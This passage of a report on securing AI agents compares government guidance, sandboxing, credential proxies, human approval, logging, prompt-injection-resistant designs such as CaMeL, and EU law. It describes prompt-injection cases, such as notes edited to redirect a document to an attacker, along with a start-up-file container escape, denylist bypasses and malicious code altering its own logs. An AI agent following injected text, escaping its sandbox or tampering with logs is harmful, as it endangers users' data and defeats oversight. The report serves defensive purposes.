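Credentials need similar limits. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. It also tells organisations to include every key and logged-in session when assessing the damage an agent could do. Attackers who broke into Langflow servers looked for stored keys, which would have been of little use to them if already expired.

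An agent can sometimes use a key without holding it. In its deployment documentation, Anthropic suggests running a proxy, an intermediary program, outside the agent's environment to add the key to each request. This would have kept the OpenAI key from malicious code in Auto-GPT's Docker version, though the code might still have run up charges by sending requests through the proxy while it was running. The same documentation recommends sharing only the folders an agent needs, preferably without write access, which would have prevented the start-up-file escape.

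Both the NCSC and the US agencies prefer a list of permitted network destinations, with everything else blocked where possible. The request-forgery flaws support this approach, because AutoGPT's filter had to anticipate every form of internal address, which a list of permitted sites avoids. But such a list suits an agent that works with two or three company services much better than one that researches products on the open web. AutoGPT could not have compared headphones if its user had needed to approve every shop and review site in advance.

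Attackers repeatedly got around the denylists in PALChain and Auto-GPT, yet ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "guardrails and hard constraints, such as deny lists". A denylist may catch an agent's mistakes and can be a useful extra layer, but it isn't a hard constraint on an attacker. The agencies' advice elsewhere to use a list of approved tools and several overlapping protections is sounder.

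### Approval for actions that matter

Advice on human approval has changed the most. In 2023, OWASP recommended that a person approve all of an agent's actions. By 2026, the six agencies asked for approval of actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. They advise organisations to classify actions in advance by likely impact and reversibility.

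The newer rule fits the evidence much better, since people refuse fewer dangerous requests as the number of prompts grows. But someone still has to classify the actions, which is difficult. Running a Python program, for example, can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the program contains and what it can access.

The agencies also want the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, to decide when it needs approval. This rules out an agent that judges its own requests, but it is less clear how the rule applies to the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, where a separate model decides whether an action may go ahead. The agencies seem open to such an arrangement, because they also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against an organisation's policy.

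*Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, draws a different lesson from an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes human vigilance as more important than technical barriers when agents are more capable. Human review may well have limited the damage in that incident, but that is a weak basis for a general rule. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and nothing suggests that people will find more capable agents easier to supervise.

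### A person to contact and a record to check

Someone who finds a flaw in an agent needs a security contact for its maintainers, while someone whose system an agent has damaged needs one for the organisation running it.

The cases strongly support having a project contact for security reports. The researchers who reported flaws in Auto-GPT and Langflow had to try several channels to reach the developers. Publishing a monitored address takes almost no effort. It doesn't guarantee a fix, but without it a maintainer who is willing to help may never see the report.

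According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deploying an agent who owns it, approves its access, monitors it and can stop it. If they can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does, "it is not ready for deployment". NIST, NSA and CISA add that companies should have a way to receive reports from outsiders affected by their agents.

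Logging has less direct support. Logs would not have prevented any of the main flaws found between 2023 and 2026, but they could have helped determine whether anyone exploited them, which is still unknown in most cases. For example, the owner of a Langflow server with good logs might have known whether attackers had obtained any files, which CrowdSec couldn't tell from outside.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Auto-GPT's official Docker set-up shared its log folder with the container in which the model's code ran, so malicious code could probably have changed the record of its own actions. Agents also produce very long and repetitive logs, as the agencies acknowledge, and few hobbyists will read one unless something has already gone wrong.

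### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage from an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. Some researchers have instead tried to design agents in which text from strangers can't determine the next action.

Simon Willison proposed one such design, the dual-model pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, so the privileged model can tell that software to display "summary 1" without seeing the summary. A malicious email could still cause a misleading summary, but it could not make the assistant delete the user's other mail. Willison admitted that this design would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

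Positive Security ruled out this design for Auto-GPT. An agent comparing headphones, for instance, might read a review that recommends another pair and then search for that pair. A language model that saw only the label "summary 1" would not know what to search for. If the software showed it the summary, the attacker's text could reach it again.

The pattern also leaves a gap in simpler tasks. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a document to the colleague named in their meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may be unable to change the plan, but could replace the colleague's address with the attacker's. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to close this gap.

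In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted text arrives. Special software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the software checks this information against a security policy. It could therefore refuse to send a confidential document to an address taken from notes that outsiders can edit, even if no model detected anything suspicious.

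Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as managing email, banking and booking travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. It also typically used almost three times as many tokens, which makes an agent slower and more expensive.

Seven percentage points is a modest loss for a protection that doesn't depend on a model detecting attacks. But the guarantee depends on how good the policies are, and someone has to write them. It also doesn't prevent a malicious document from producing a false summary. CaMeL also works less well when the data determines what the agent should do, as when a user asks it to work through a to-do list in an email. Much of Auto-GPT's work was of this kind, so the average result on AgentDojo probably understates the loss for such an agent.

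*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs that restrict agents in similar ways. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular purposes. OWASP gave similar advice in 2023. This also explains why Auto-GPT was so hard to secure, since it appealed to people because they could give it almost any goal.

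The six agencies include a weaker version of this approach in their guidance. They recommend fixed sequences of steps that limit an agent's planning, but they also recommend filters for prompt injection and prompts that rank some instructions above others. They say input controls can only partly reduce the risk. An organisation that adopted only the filters and the ranking would still depend on a model to tell instructions from data.

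### What products do by default

Default settings probably affect more users than guidance does, because guidance reaches only the people who read it. Defaults differ widely among current agents. For example, Claude Code now has an automated reviewer turned on, whereas OpenClaw runs commands without a sandbox or approval prompts.

Developers can also weaken safe defaults. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that many people run coding agents with automatic acceptance turned on, which gives the agent all the developer's permissions with very little supervision. OWASP gives no figure, but Anthropic's data on how often Claude Code users bypass permission checks make the claim credible.

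Anthropic's deployment documentation describes limits on files, network access and credentials as options that developers can apply "when needed". This is reasonable for a toolkit with many uses, because no single set of network rules would suit them all. But a developer who copies a simple example without reading about secure deployment may leave out protections that Anthropic recommends.

### What the rules cost

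Isolation makes agents less useful, as Auto-GPT's users found when its clean container lacked common Python libraries. Isolation limits a personal assistant even more, because the assistant needs its user's messages and accounts. The six agencies accept this loss of usefulness and advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

That choice is easy for an electricity company but harder for someone who wants help sorting holiday photos. Some of the drawbacks are also smaller than they look. For example, if the container lacks a library the agent needs, the user can add it instead of running the agent outside the container.

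The burden on volunteers is a more serious objection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains more than 100 recommended practices, including cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged action and several independent monitoring systems. The agencies wrote it for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and expecting one person with a free project to follow all of it would make little sense.

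Even without a security team, a small project's maintainers can publish a security contact address, keep the agent away from its own settings, share as few folders as possible and make the safer mode the default. If they can no longer fix serious flaws, they can say so on the project's page. Such a notice would have helped SuperAGI's users.

Experimental software deserves different standards in one respect, because a developer who shares a prototype hasn't promised that it will work, and strict rules could keep useful ideas from being published. But that is a better reason to let people take risks than to make the risky setting the default. A default sandbox protects beginners who may not know when one is missing, and experts can turn it off in a minute. The label "experimental" also protects fewer people as a project grows. For example, after LangChain moved its dangerous components to a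 separate package, developers kept downloading that package.

### What European law requires of maintainers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into legal duties for products with digital elements. It doesn't mention agents, but it can cover software that people install on their own computers or servers. A company that sells such software must deliver it with a secure default configuration, publish a contact address for reports of flaws, and provide security updates. The product must also record relevant security events.

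The Act exempts people who publish free, open-source software without making money from it, and people who contribute code to a project for which someone else is responsible. Nakajima's original BabyAGI, a prototype he shared in his spare time, would almost certainly have been exempt. Auto-GPT's status would have been less clear because a company published it, and would have depended on whether that company was earning money from it.

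The Act gives an intermediate status, "open-source software steward", to organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy that covers how they handle flaws, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, report attacks, but regulators cannot fine them for breaking the Act's rules. The foundation behind OpenClaw may well qualify as a steward, although it could face heavier duties for any paid products of its own.

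A steward doesn't have to meet the rule on secure defaults, but a company that sells a product built on a steward's software does. Such a company might therefore need to stop OpenClaw from running commands without a sandbox or approval by default. The Act also requires a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This puts some of the work on businesses that profit from the code, which partly answers the objection about volunteers.

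Under the Act's original timetable, companies have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products put on the market before that date are subject only to the reporting duty unless someone substantially changes them afterwards. The Act is therefore unlikely to lead to a fix for an abandoned program such as SuperAGI.
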